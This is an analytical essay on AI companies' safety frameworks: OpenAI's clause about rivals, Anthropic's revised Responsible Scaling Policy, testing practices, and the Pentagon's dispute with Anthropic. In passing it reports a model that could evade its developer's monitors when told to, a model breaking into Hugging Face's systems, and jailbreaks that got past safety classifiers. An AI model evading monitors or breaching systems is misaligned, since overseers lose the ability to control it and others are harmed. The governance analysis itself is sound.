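Fortune (2025) pointed out that OpenAI had previously promised not to release any model above medium risk. The change was a smaller retreat than it sounds, because OpenAI had measured the old risk level after adding safeguards, so even a very capable model could qualify. It reran the capability tests on the protected model, which could pass by refusing the test questions even if a clever user could get round the refusals. Under the new method, OpenAI lists the ways a disaster could happen and gathers evidence that its safeguards block each one. This is a better way to reason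 about safeguards, though it relies on judgment instead of a score.

OpenAI also gave more attention to misalignment. It now distinguishes protection against malicious users from protection against a model that causes harm by itself, and some of its requirements apply even when only OpenAI's staff use the model. It also began treating self-improvement as a separate danger. A model would be rated Critical in this category if, for example, it let OpenAI make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustained that pace for several months.

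OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework and left it to its ordinary usage rules, although Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework that September. OpenAI also moved nuclear weapons and a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown to a list of subjects for further research. It gave safety drills lower priority, preferring to test its safeguards by continuously attacking them.

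Fortune reported that experts were divided over the result, with some praising the clearer categories. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* judged the new version better than the old one, but "totally inadequate, especially for misalignment risks". OpenAI had not said how sure it must be that its safeguards work, so the framework committed it to little. Two careful people could disagree, on the same evidence, about whether a risk was "sufficiently" small.

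OpenAI's chief executive, or someone they appoint, settles such disagreements. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but OpenAI's leaders choose its members and can decide without it. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

### The clause about rivals

OpenAI added a section on rivals' models to its safety framework. If another frontier developer develops or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires for that kind of capability. It reasoned that such a model would increase the danger to the world whatever OpenAI did, and would limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could help.

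To adjust its safeguards under the clause, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the adjustment publicly. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's and share information to support that claim. OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met these conditions, and the clause does not require it to restore its safeguards if the rival strengthens its own.

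*OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025) linked the clause to growing pressure on developers to release models quickly. OpenAI has never publicly announced using the clause. Because the clause requires an announcement, this is fairly good evidence that OpenAI has not formally used it.

OpenAI began treating its own models as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. By June, the best open-weight models, whose safeguards anyone can remove, were only months behind the leaders in hacking. OpenAI could plausibly have argued by the autumn that a rival had met the clause's condition, but instead it strengthened its safeguards against hacking with each major release.

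The Safety Advisory Group also considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models and their known safeguards when it makes ordinary decisions about whether OpenAI's safeguards are sufficient. A rival's carelessness could therefore influence a release without OpenAI invoking the clause or telling the public.

### Rivals in other companies' frameworks

Anthropic had a similar clause first. Its 2023 policy allowed looser restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. In October 2024, six months before OpenAI's update, Anthropic widened the clause to say it might lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones, because it would be adding little to the risk. It promised that if it did so, it would acknowledge the danger and press the US government to regulate.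 Anthropic rewrote the policy again in February 2026, and METR's *Published company policies* listed version 3.1 that June.

In footnotes, OpenAI credited Anthropic's policy for the reports it now writes on capabilities and safeguards, and Meta's policy for its criteria for choosing which dangers to track. These footnotes are some of the best evidence for Anthropic's idea of a race to the top, because they show OpenAI borrowing safety practices from competitors. OpenAI did not credit anyone for the clause about rivals. But companies that borrow precautions from one another's frameworks can also borrow exceptions like this one.

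Meta's framework of February 2025 has no separate clause about rivals, but its definition of a critical model can have a similar effect. Meta treats a model as critical if it would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, and its model arguably no longer meets that test once a rival has released one that enables the same catastrophe.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, makes rivals part of the routine assessment. When Google DeepMind decides whether the risk of misuse is acceptable, it may consider what other public models can do and how well protected they are. It reasons that if similar models have few safeguards, releasing its own probably adds little risk. It may also accept weaker security for its model weights than it recommends if that security matches what others provide for comparable models. Unlike OpenAI, Google DeepMind does not have to announce an adjustment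 or stay above its rival's standard.

Google DeepMind wrote that some of its measures would protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". For a model that could fully automate the company's research on AI capabilities, it recommends very strong security but says the whole field must adopt it. An outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, found that the update was an improvement but still relied on internal judgment, with limited external accountability. Under such rules, outsiders might never learn that a competitor's weak safeguards had swayed a decision.

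### Three companies and one defector

The case for these clauses is that if a rival has already released a dangerous model, a careful company that holds back an equivalent one loses customers and influence while making the world hardly any safer. Defenders can add that a company would probably break an absolute promise under this pressure anyway, and that publishing an exception with conditions is more honest than quietly breaking the promise. Critics reply that if every company has such a clause, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them.

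Suppose companies A, B and C each have a 1% chance of causing a disaster while they keep full safeguards. C then cuts its safeguards, and its risk rises to 4%. B confirms this and relaxes too, but stays somewhat stricter than C, at 3%. A now faces two less careful competitors and does the same. These numbers are invented, and the result depends on how the disasters would come about.

| | Each company's risk is a separate accident | Malicious users choose the least protected model |
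|---|---|---|
| All three keep full safeguards | 3.0% | 1% |
| C cuts its safeguards | 5.9% | 4% |
| B relaxes to 3% | 7.8% | 4% |
| A relaxes to 3% | 9.7% | 4% |

The defenders are correct in the right-hand column, because a terrorist who can use C's model gains nothing from B's, so B's restraint protects nobody. In the left-hand column the critics are correct, because A and B together add 3.8 percentage points to the risk. That is more than C added by defecting, although A and B are each still more careful than C.

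The right-hand column describes misuse, but only if C's model is as capable and as easy to obtain as the others. The left-hand column is closer to misalignment, because C's carelessness doesn't make B's model any less likely to escape B's control.

OpenAI's clause covers all the dangers OpenAI tracks, including self-improvement, where the main fear is losing control of the model. Its condition about overall risk should stop B from relaxing in the left-hand column, if B applies it honestly. But B would be estimating very uncertain risks while losing business to C. Google DeepMind handles this better in one respect, because it lists rivals' models as a consideration when judging safeguards against misuse but not when judging safeguards against misalignment. It does consider rivals in both cases when setting the security of its weights.

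OpenAI's wording limits how far the critics' chain can lower safeguards. B must remain more protective than C, so the standard can fall close to C's but no lower, unless C cuts its safeguards again. How often a chain starts depends on how many developers could start it. If each rival has a 10% chance of defecting in a given year, a company with two rivals has a 19% chance of at least one defection. With seven rivals, roughly the number near the frontier in spring 2026, the chance is 52%.

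A clause about rivals sets out what a company will do after containment has failed, and only the public warning it includes contributes to containment. Anthropic's 2024 version came closer to what Karnofsky wanted because it required the company to ask the government for help.

### Testing times and late reports

Companies were cutting corners on safety testing before OpenAI wrote any exception for rivals. At the Bletchley summit in 2023, four major developers agreed to let government testers examine their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not done so, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. The following month, OpenAI squeezed its safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date, employees later told the Washington Post.

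The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week with o3. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, and one of them said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI answered that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation. METR, which tested o3 before its release, also wrote that it had relatively little time.

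Automation can shorten some tests without weakening them. But if testers needed two months to find certain abilities in GPT-4, a week is unlikely to be enough for a stronger model. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows such short testing because it relies on automated tests that suit frequent releases, with slower investigations by experts only when the Safety Advisory Group asks for them.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, but did not publish the model's first safety documentation until April 16. The document was short and did not mention the Frontier Safety Framework. Google said the release was experimental, and it published a fuller report later that month. In August, 60 British members of parliament signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul pledge. Google may have tested the model before releasing it, but people used it for three weeks before anyone outside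 the company could check.

Also in April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI missed its own May deadline to finish the draft framework it had brought to Paris, and released Grok 4 in July without publishing safety results. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticized xAI by name, and in August it published the finished framework and Grok 4's safety results. xAI had no legal duty in the United States to publish either, so informal pressure evidently played some part.

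In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards against misalignment that the company's safety framework required for a model rated High in cybersecurity. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant the requirement to cover only models that could also work independently for long periods. The framework's table mentions such independence in its description of the danger, but not in its list of required safeguards. The Midas Project's reading was the more natural one, but OpenAI had written the rule and was the first to interpret it.

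The group argued that OpenAI had therefore broken California's new law. Three months later the company published a separate document on how it meets legal requirements in California and Europe. OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and said it includes some practices that go beyond the law. Separating the two documents may make it harder to enforce promises that appear only in the Preparedness Framework, though no court has decided this.

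### Scoring the promises

Broader scores are a useful check on individual cases, which are easy to cherry-pick. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani, 2025) uses a detailed rubric to score sixteen companies on public evidence that they had kept eight promises from 2023. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, while the average was just over half. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero.

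A company scored zero if it disclosed nothing the researchers could count, so some of the eleven may still have had decent security. The study measures openness better than conduct. OpenAI, for example, earned the top score in the same year its testers complained of having only days for testing.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) graded the text of the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where failures can kill people. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored 52%, so a race to the top in which companies only copied one another would still have left them with about half of what the researchers thought necessary.

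### The first Critical model

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it was still developing (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). Its 2025 safety framework required it to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had also written that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

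OpenAI slowed down but did not halt entirely. It paused Astra work that fell short of stricter security rules, stopped one important stage of training for two weeks on models meant for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold. These steps came soon after another of its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems, so the framework was not the only cause. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the new monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models. OpenAI would not have accepted the delays and extra computing if it had cared only about speed.

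The large run restarted on August 28. On September 1, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was Critical and announced that its safeguards were good enough for release. It justified the decision by its own safeguards, without mentioning any rival's weaker ones. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of jailbreak attempts seeking forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for the previous model. On September 3, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and limited access to its most advanced hacking abilities.

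Twenty-seven days passed between the first warning and the release. In that time OpenAI decided what safeguards a Critical model needed, built them and judged them sufficient, under a framework that set no standard for Critical safeguards. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also disclosed that Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI considered the model better aligned than its predecessor and treated monitoring as a second line of defense. OpenAI may have been right, but the framework gave outsiders no fixed standard for checking its judgment.

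In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which was behind the framework, in July, but the company denied it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI announced on August 18 that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated to 2023. In September, OpenAI released its first Critical model under the old framework. It had apparently published no replacement by early December, so the April 2025 text, including the clause about rivals, remained in force.

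## Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic removed the commitment to pause from its policy, which many other companies had used as a model for their own frameworks. Karnofsky led the revision, which he had been pushing for since February 2025, the month after he joined Anthropic. OpenAI's framework still had a similar commitment in 2026, requiring the company to halt work on its most dangerous models until it had specified safeguards for them.

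### How the original policy worked

Anthropic's RSP grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 applied to the models of 2023. The stricter ASL-3 would apply once a model could, for example, give real help to someone making a biological weapon. When it announced the 2026 revision, Anthropic (2026) explained that it had left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it could not yet tell what such capable models would require.

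Under the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic had to test its models each time their effective computing power (computing adjusted for better methods) grew fourfold, or after three months of further improvements. The tests were meant to warn of a dangerous model while it was still about a sixfold increase in effective computing power away. If the next level's safeguards weren't ready in time, Anthropic had to stop training or delay the release. As late as May 2025, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the RSP as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe, unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

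METR had foreseen that cautious companies might stop while incautious ones rushed ahead. Its 2023 proposal therefore included an escape clause, which Karnofsky quoted in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. A company could continue if it thought the risk from other developers was unacceptably high and it had tried everything else, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would then have to tell its staff, its board and the government that it was using the clause and that its own work was no longer safe. Anthropic's October 2024 clause was easier to use because it did not require the company to exhaust other options first.

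Anthropic loosened other parts of the policy before 2026. In October 2024 it replaced the fixed tests and the sixfold margin with a written argument that a model was far enough from each threshold. It also admitted small breaches, such as finishing one round of tests three days late. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each new safety level before building models that needed the level below.

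### What the third safety level achieved

Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It did so because it could no longer make a good case that the model would give little help to novices trying to make biological weapons, though it had no proof that the model was dangerous.

The plan for preventing misuse, which Anthropic (2026) keeps on its policy page, had four layers:

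- Anthropic would vet customers who needed looser rules, such as safety testers.
- Classifiers, which are separate AI models trained to spot dangerous content, would check requests and answers in real time.
- Slower, more thorough checks would follow.
- Staff would retrain the classifiers whenever someone found a way around them.

Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks as it did without something like the RSP. The classifiers had to work in the company's products and on its partners' platforms. They also blocked some harmless requests, so someone had to handle complaints and decide which customers to exempt. This work required help from busy people in many departments, and a public promise gave them a shared reason to help. Karnofsky is unsure whether the result justified the effort.

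The protection is incomplete. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, estimated in reply to Karnofsky that anyone could get a dangerous answer out of a model with about ten hours of work. His main example was a test involving a chemical weapon that the safeguards did not cover. One of the people behind the test said they later got past the biological filters too, with roughly 40 hours of work, and that the flaw was fixed after they reported it. The 40 hours of work will not stop a determined group, but each failed attempt gives Anthropic a chance to notice the attack.

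The other half of ASL-3, protecting model weights from theft, went less smoothly. Anthropic concentrated on limiting how fast data can leave its systems, which makes it harder to copy anything as large as a model. Karnofsky thought this was a reasonable bet but worried that it had taken effort away from duller improvements that protect against many kinds of attack. Staff also disagreed about what the standard required. Some thought even skilled employees with authorized access to the weights should be unable to steal them, which Karnofsky considered unrealistic in the time available.

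On May 14, 2025, days before activating ASL-3, Anthropic amended the policy to exclude sophisticated insiders from the standard. It argued that novices were more likely to get dangerous help through a widely shared jailbreak than through stolen weights, and that few employees could carry out such a theft. The argument is reasonable, but the amendment meant that Anthropic met its first major deadline partly by narrowing the requirement.

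### What changed in version 3.0

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) argues that the total risk depends on every developer, and that if one company pauses while others go ahead, those with the weakest protections will set the pace and the careful company will lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore separated what it plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

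| When AI can | Anthropic's own plan | What it recommends for every developer |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that individuals and small teams are not much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Help expert teams make new weapons far deadlier than past catastrophes | Apply ASL-3 safeguards to more uses, and advise governments on detection | The same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with much stronger security |
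| Sabotage important work, including the training of its successors | Report on the models' abilities, behavior and monitoring | A strong argument that models will not do this in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely |
| Greatly speed up AI research | Ambitious security research, records of all critical development work, alignment tests and outside review | A strong argument covering top-tier states, malicious insiders and the models themselves |

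Anthropic no longer promises to stop if it can't meet the standards in the right-hand column. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) pointed out that it kept its existing safeguards. But if a model can do the work of an entry-level AI researcher, Anthropic no longer promises to make a written case that it has reduced the risks of misalignment to an acceptable level.

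The Frontier Safety Roadmap, one of two kinds of public document that Anthropic added, lists goals that Anthropic calls ambitious but achievable and on which it will grade itself. One is to become better at finding jailbreaks than the hundreds of outsiders who compete for Anthropic's rewards. Another is to keep central records of AI development and have AI search them for suspicious behavior by people or models. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met two goals, by launching its security research projects and finishing an internal report on data retention. Both were among the easier goals, since launching the research projects is much less work than making them succeed.

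Risk Reports appear every three to six months. In each one, Anthropic must estimate the overall risk from its models, including unreleased ones that are significantly more dangerous than the public ones, and explain why the benefits justify it. If Anthropic decides that the risk across the industry is high but continues partly because rivals' models are dangerous anyway, it must also compare itself with those rivals and describe what it has done to get governments to act. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint directors, must both approve the report.

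Version 3.0 requires outside review only if a report covers a model that greatly speeds up AI research and the public version leaves out information readers need to judge the risk. The reviewers would see almost everything and publish their opinion. They could not have a financial stake in Anthropic or close personal ties to its staff. Karnofsky acknowledged that such people are hard to find. Many Anthropic employees have friends in AI safety and may become major donors to the non-profits best able to do the work. Anthropic had started trial reviews before any were required.

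### What Anthropic promises about competitors

An appendix on competitors contains the remaining promises to delay. If Anthropic has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have a model that greatly speeds up AI research, it will hold back its own until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor near that level can make such a case, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. If a single competitor finds a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

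None of this requires Anthropic to delay in a close race with at least one careless competitor, which is the situation Karnofsky described in 2022. In spring 2026 seven developers were within about eight months of the frontier, so Anthropic could rarely be sure of a long lead. The condition about competitors' safety is also hard to meet, because it applies to all of them. If each competitor independently had an 80% chance of being able to show that its models are safe, the chance that all of them could would be about 51% with three competitors (0.8³) and 21% with seven. The 80% figure is invented, but every additional competitor makes the condition less likely to hold.

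GovAI noted that Anthropic had also reversed its default. Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards, which it could lower if competitors were careless. It now starts with weaker ones and raises them if competitors are careful or it has a clear lead. This matters most when Anthropic can't tell what its competitors are doing, which it expects to happen often. The strict rules would previously have stayed in place in that situation, but Anthropic is now free to continue.

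### Later versions

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. Version 3.1, in April, clarified that Anthropic could still pause whenever it thought it should. Later that month, version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust demand an outside review and approve the reviewers, which partly fixed the weakness in the original rule. Version 3.3, in May, redefined the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons.

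Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8 and was apparently still in force in early December. In it, Anthropic states that it "would strongly consider pausing" even where no rule requires it. Under this version, Anthropic no longer has to give the full Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance, only to at least 200 employees. Others receive a lightly edited version.

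The threshold for automated AI research changed twice in these months. Anthropic first defined it as two years of AI progress in one year, then clarified that this meant progress in the models' abilities, not researchers' productivity. In July it added that a steady or slowing rate of progress would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Anthropic admitted that the threshold was hard to define. That supports Karnofsky's view that companies can't write precise rules years ahead, but it also means Anthropic keeps redefining the threshold that triggers its strictest obligations.

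### The grey zone

Karnofsky defended the revision mainly by pointing to what he called the grey zone, in which a company can no longer show that the risk is low and nobody can yet show that it is high. The original plan assumed that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would be strong enough to persuade other companies and governments to act. He now thought he had been wrong to imagine a single threshold that would come early enough to prevent serious risk but late enough for the evidence to convince the world.

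Karnofsky's example was biology. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could not rule out the danger. To learn more, it supported a large trial of whether AI helps people with real laboratory work. The results were still ambiguous, partly because stronger models had appeared by the time such studies finished. Nine months after activating ASL-3, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expected that a company that paused on such ambiguous evidence would seem to be "crying wolf".

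This fits his 2022 premise that evidence of danger would be ambiguous. The evidence on automated research was ambiguous too. Two weeks before the revision, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher, but wrote that the possibility was becoming harder to rule out and that its assessments were "more subjective than we would like".

Hacking turned out differently, as the US government's reaction to Claude Mythos Preview showed less than two months after the revision. Testers can let a model attack a copy of a real system without harming anyone, but they have no equally convincing test for biological weapons or for a model's aims. The grey zone is therefore wide for misalignment, the danger that most worried Karnofsky, but he was too pessimistic about whether any demonstration could persuade a government to act.

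A forum commenter called aysja argued instead that the same ambiguity is a reason for stricter limits, because if nobody can measure the risk, no company can know that it is safe to continue. Karnofsky replied that strict commitments aren't necessarily less reckless than flexible ones, and that he thought the new policy would do more to reduce risk worldwide.

A pause can warn others or serve as a precaution, and the grey zone weakens only its value as a warning. Not building a model that might be dangerous still removes the danger from that model, whether or not anyone else is persuaded. Karnofsky's case against pausing as a precaution therefore depends on his separate argument that stopping alone would achieve little because others would carry on.

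### Pressure on the people judging the risk

Under the old policy, admitting that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic to stop. Karnofsky wrote that he had felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track. He did not think the company had yet made unreasonable judgments. In a later reply, he explained that he meant psychological pressure, not orders from executives.

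Simple arithmetic shows how this could work. Suppose a company loses C by declaring a threshold crossed, and eventually loses D, through accidents or lost trust, by failing to declare a real crossing. If it thinks the chance of a real crossing is p, it gains from declaring only when p × D is greater than C. Suppose D is 100. If declaring means a long pause, with a loss of 60, the company should wait until it is 60% sure. If the loss from pausing is more than 100, it should never declare. If declaring means only a more worrying report, with a loss of 5, it should declare when it is 5% sure.

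Karnofsky is probably right that dropping the commitment to pause makes honest reports easier. But an honest report protects people only if someone acts on it, and the policy no longer requires Anthropic to. As aysja pointed out, the company still has a commercial reason to release its models. That pressure once made it tempting to call a model safe, and may now tempt the company to say that the benefits justify the risk.

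Anthropic had also found a less drastic way to deal with the pressure, which was to take precautions without deciding whether a model had crossed the threshold. It did this in both of its uncertain cases, activating ASL-3 for Opus 4 and publishing a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. This worked because the precautions were manageable. Karnofsky worried about higher thresholds, where the only precaution might be to stop.

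### Security targets that no company could meet

The old policy left ASL-4 vague, but people generally understood it to require protecting the weights against state-backed hackers. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of needing it within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to meet that standard in time without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the company's products so severely that the effect would be similar. He cited a study in which RAND, a research organization, described its highest security level as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies.

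Few of his critics disagreed. Habryka said he had warned Anthropic employees for years that the target was out of reach, and that they had replied that he didn't know enough about security. He believed their confidence had done harm, because some people in AI safety supported racing China on the assumption that China could not steal the leading models.

However, Karnofsky wrote that when he helped design these policies, he already thought a company could not protect its weights from states if powerful AI arrived soon. He supported the target anyway, expecting people to work towards it and "figure something out" if time ran short. Under an if-then commitment, a company that can't provide the safeguards in time is also supposed to stop. The fact that the safeguards were impossible is a good reason to doubt that Anthropic would have kept its promise, but it doesn't show that building the models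 without them is safe.

Karnofsky's argument about daily work is better. Staff preparing for ASL-3 knew what to build, but those preparing for ASL-4 could only gamble on unlikely breakthroughs or make small improvements and hope the deadline would not come. He said he would run a race faster if he were trying to beat his personal record rather than the world record. The Roadmap therefore sets goals that the people responsible think they can meet. It may well produce more security than an impossible standard would, though less than Anthropic thinks the whole industry needs.

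### Whether any company would pause alone

Karnofsky did not believe any frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like the RSP. He did not see the race as a coordination problem, so he thought some companies close behind would treat a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity. In his view, Anthropic would look alarmist and lose influence, while its competitors would find it easier to raise money and hire. He also argued that whoever is ahead in a race is in the best position to propose a draw.

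Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, defended the change in similar terms, telling TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models".

Events later in 2026 mostly support the prediction, because no frontier developer stopped for long. But OpenAI's framework contributed to its partial halt over Astra in August, when several competitors were close behind. A promise to stop for a few weeks may be more believable than a promise to stop for as long as it takes, and Anthropic could have kept a commitment to a limited pause.

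Karnofsky also had some influence over whether his prediction came true. If the company best known for its promise to pause announces that nobody will pause alone, other companies have less reason to try. He recognized the danger of encouraging a race to the bottom, but thought it would be worse to drop the promise at the last moment, with a dangerous model ready. He accepted that a pause by one company might be right in some future situation, and said he had privately written down what that might look like. Habryka asked him to publish it. Without it, outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic is in a situation where its own adviser would want it to stop.

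### What employees had told people

Many of the replies were less about the new policy than about what Anthropic's staff had said about the old one. Habryka wrote that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the RSP was binding and that he should hold Anthropic to it. He quoted an exchange in which a critic complained that the RSP was unclear about when Anthropic would really pause. Evan Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear" and suggested that the critic hadn't read it. Hubinger also cited Anthropic's promise to define the next level's conditions in advance, a promise the company dropped in March 2025.

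Hubinger replied in 2026 that he had been explaining what the text required, not promising that it would never change. The RSP had always allowed revisions. But people who ask when a company would pause want to know what it will do, and they can learn only part of that from a rule the company can change before it has to pause.

Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supported the revision, thought Habryka had chosen a poor example in Hubinger. But he agreed that much of the first version's text, and many statements by employees in 2023 and 2024, had made the commitments seem far more ironclad than they were. He called this poor judgment, including on his own part. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI governance, said Anthropic had used the apparent firmness to dismiss critics, recruit people worried about safety and argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more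 open to regulation. Thomas accepted that the apparent firmness had played some part in recruitment, but thought the aim had been to make regulation more likely.

Even Habryka agreed that Karnofsky himself had been consistent. Karnofsky had suggested in his 2024 Carnegie paper that companies might abandon their commitments if a less careful developer was about to overtake them. He said he had rarely seen specific evidence of who had promised what, but accepted there was probably some truth in the complaints. He also wrote that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it would pause.

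Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read blog on AI, gave Anthropic credit for admitting the change before it had to act on it. But in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, published in April 2026, he argued that the company had broken promises people relied on, and that this would make it harder for companies and governments to trust one another. He wanted employees to stop using the word "commitment" and say what the company was "intending" to do. He noted that hardly anyone thought Anthropic should pause merely because it had promised to. Habryka, for example, called the old policy unworkable but still wanted the company held accountable for having made it.

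That position is consistent, because a company that faces no consequences for dropping a promise it should never have made has little reason to be careful about the next one. The damage also extends beyond Anthropic, because any agreement among rivals to slow down would depend on each believing what the others say.

Williams and Freund of GovAI disliked the revision at first but came to see it more favorably. They thought Anthropic could keep its commitment to pause and fall behind, keep it and later use the escape clause, or drop it openly and offer something in exchange. They preferred the last option because a company planning to use the clause would be tempted to argue that its own models added little risk. They also valued the Risk Reports, especially for covering unreleased models, which no other frontier company assessed in such a structured way.

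They still feared that other companies would copy the weaker promise without the new reports, and complained that Anthropic mostly judged its own work. They suggested that it could at least promise a minimum number of staff or amount of money for its safety goals. They also argued that if only regulation could solve the problem of competition, Anthropic should have been pushing harder for it. By the end of the year, Anthropic was planning a separate policy on the pace of development.

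### How hard the promise was to abandon

The RSP was hard to change, as Karnofsky had hoped in 2022. Staff were discussing something like the new version by January 2025, and the revision took about a year of work, which Karnofsky called long and effortful. Anthropic then had to justify itself in public and faced weeks of criticism.

But nobody blocked the change. Karnofsky had relied on employees to defend such promises, and several who had defended this one now agreed that it should be dropped. Thomas described a feeling like mourning for the original policy but thought the new one was better. The board approved the change. No law prevented it, because California's SB 53 lets developers rewrite their frameworks and Anthropic, like OpenAI, handles its legal duties in a separate document.

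Anthropic built the ASL-3 safeguards it had promised, though it narrowed the security standard somewhat, and it kept them when it rewrote the policy. It never had to pause under the old rules, and it removed the promise to pause before reaching the levels where that promise might have been very hard to keep. A commitment that lasts only until it becomes hard to keep can still improve a company's safeguards, but it can't stop a developer that badly wants to go ahead, which is what the 2022 strategy most needed.

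Karnofsky came to see the difficulty of revising the RSP as a defect. He had not expected people to treat the policy as a set of fixed promises, and wrote that he would have pushed for a far less ambitious one if he had. He still wanted future revisions to meet some resistance, though less than this one had.

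## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

On February 24, 2026, the day Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, met Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Hegseth wanted Anthropic to give up two limits on what the American military could do with Claude. Anthropic refused, and within days the government labeled it a risk to national security.

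In 2022 Karnofsky counted governments among the possible cautious actors and hoped they would restrain careless companies. In this dispute, however, the US government penalized Anthropic for insisting on limits.

### The two limits

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. According to the undisputed facts in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Anthropic had passed 18 months of vetting for Top Secret work, and in July 2025 it won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than those for ordinary customers, and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could pick and attack a target without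 a human decision. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these terms and could not see how the Pentagon used the model.

In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. Amodei argued that AI made new kinds of surveillance possible that existing law did not address, and that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons. The dispute then escalated quickly:

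- **January 9, 2026:** Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.
- **February 24:** He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act, the law behind Biden's 2023 reporting order, to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.
- **February 26:** Amodei refused. Fortune (2026) reported his complaint that the Pentagon's latest wording had "made virtually no progress" on either limit.
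- **February 27:** President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and said that no military contractor could do any business with the company.
- **March 3:** Hegseth formally designated Anthropic under two separate laws. The company received notice the next day, and on March 9 it sued in both California and Washington.

Hegseth's two threats were hard to reconcile, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to the military and the other treated it as indispensable.

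### What the label does and what it cost

The government usually applies the supply-chain label to companies it suspects of ties to hostile governments (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*). The label lets the Pentagon exclude a company from certain contracts and stop other contractors from using the company's products on them. The two laws define the risk differently, which largely explains why Anthropic won one case and lost the other.

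| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage or subvert a national security system | Sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" information technology |
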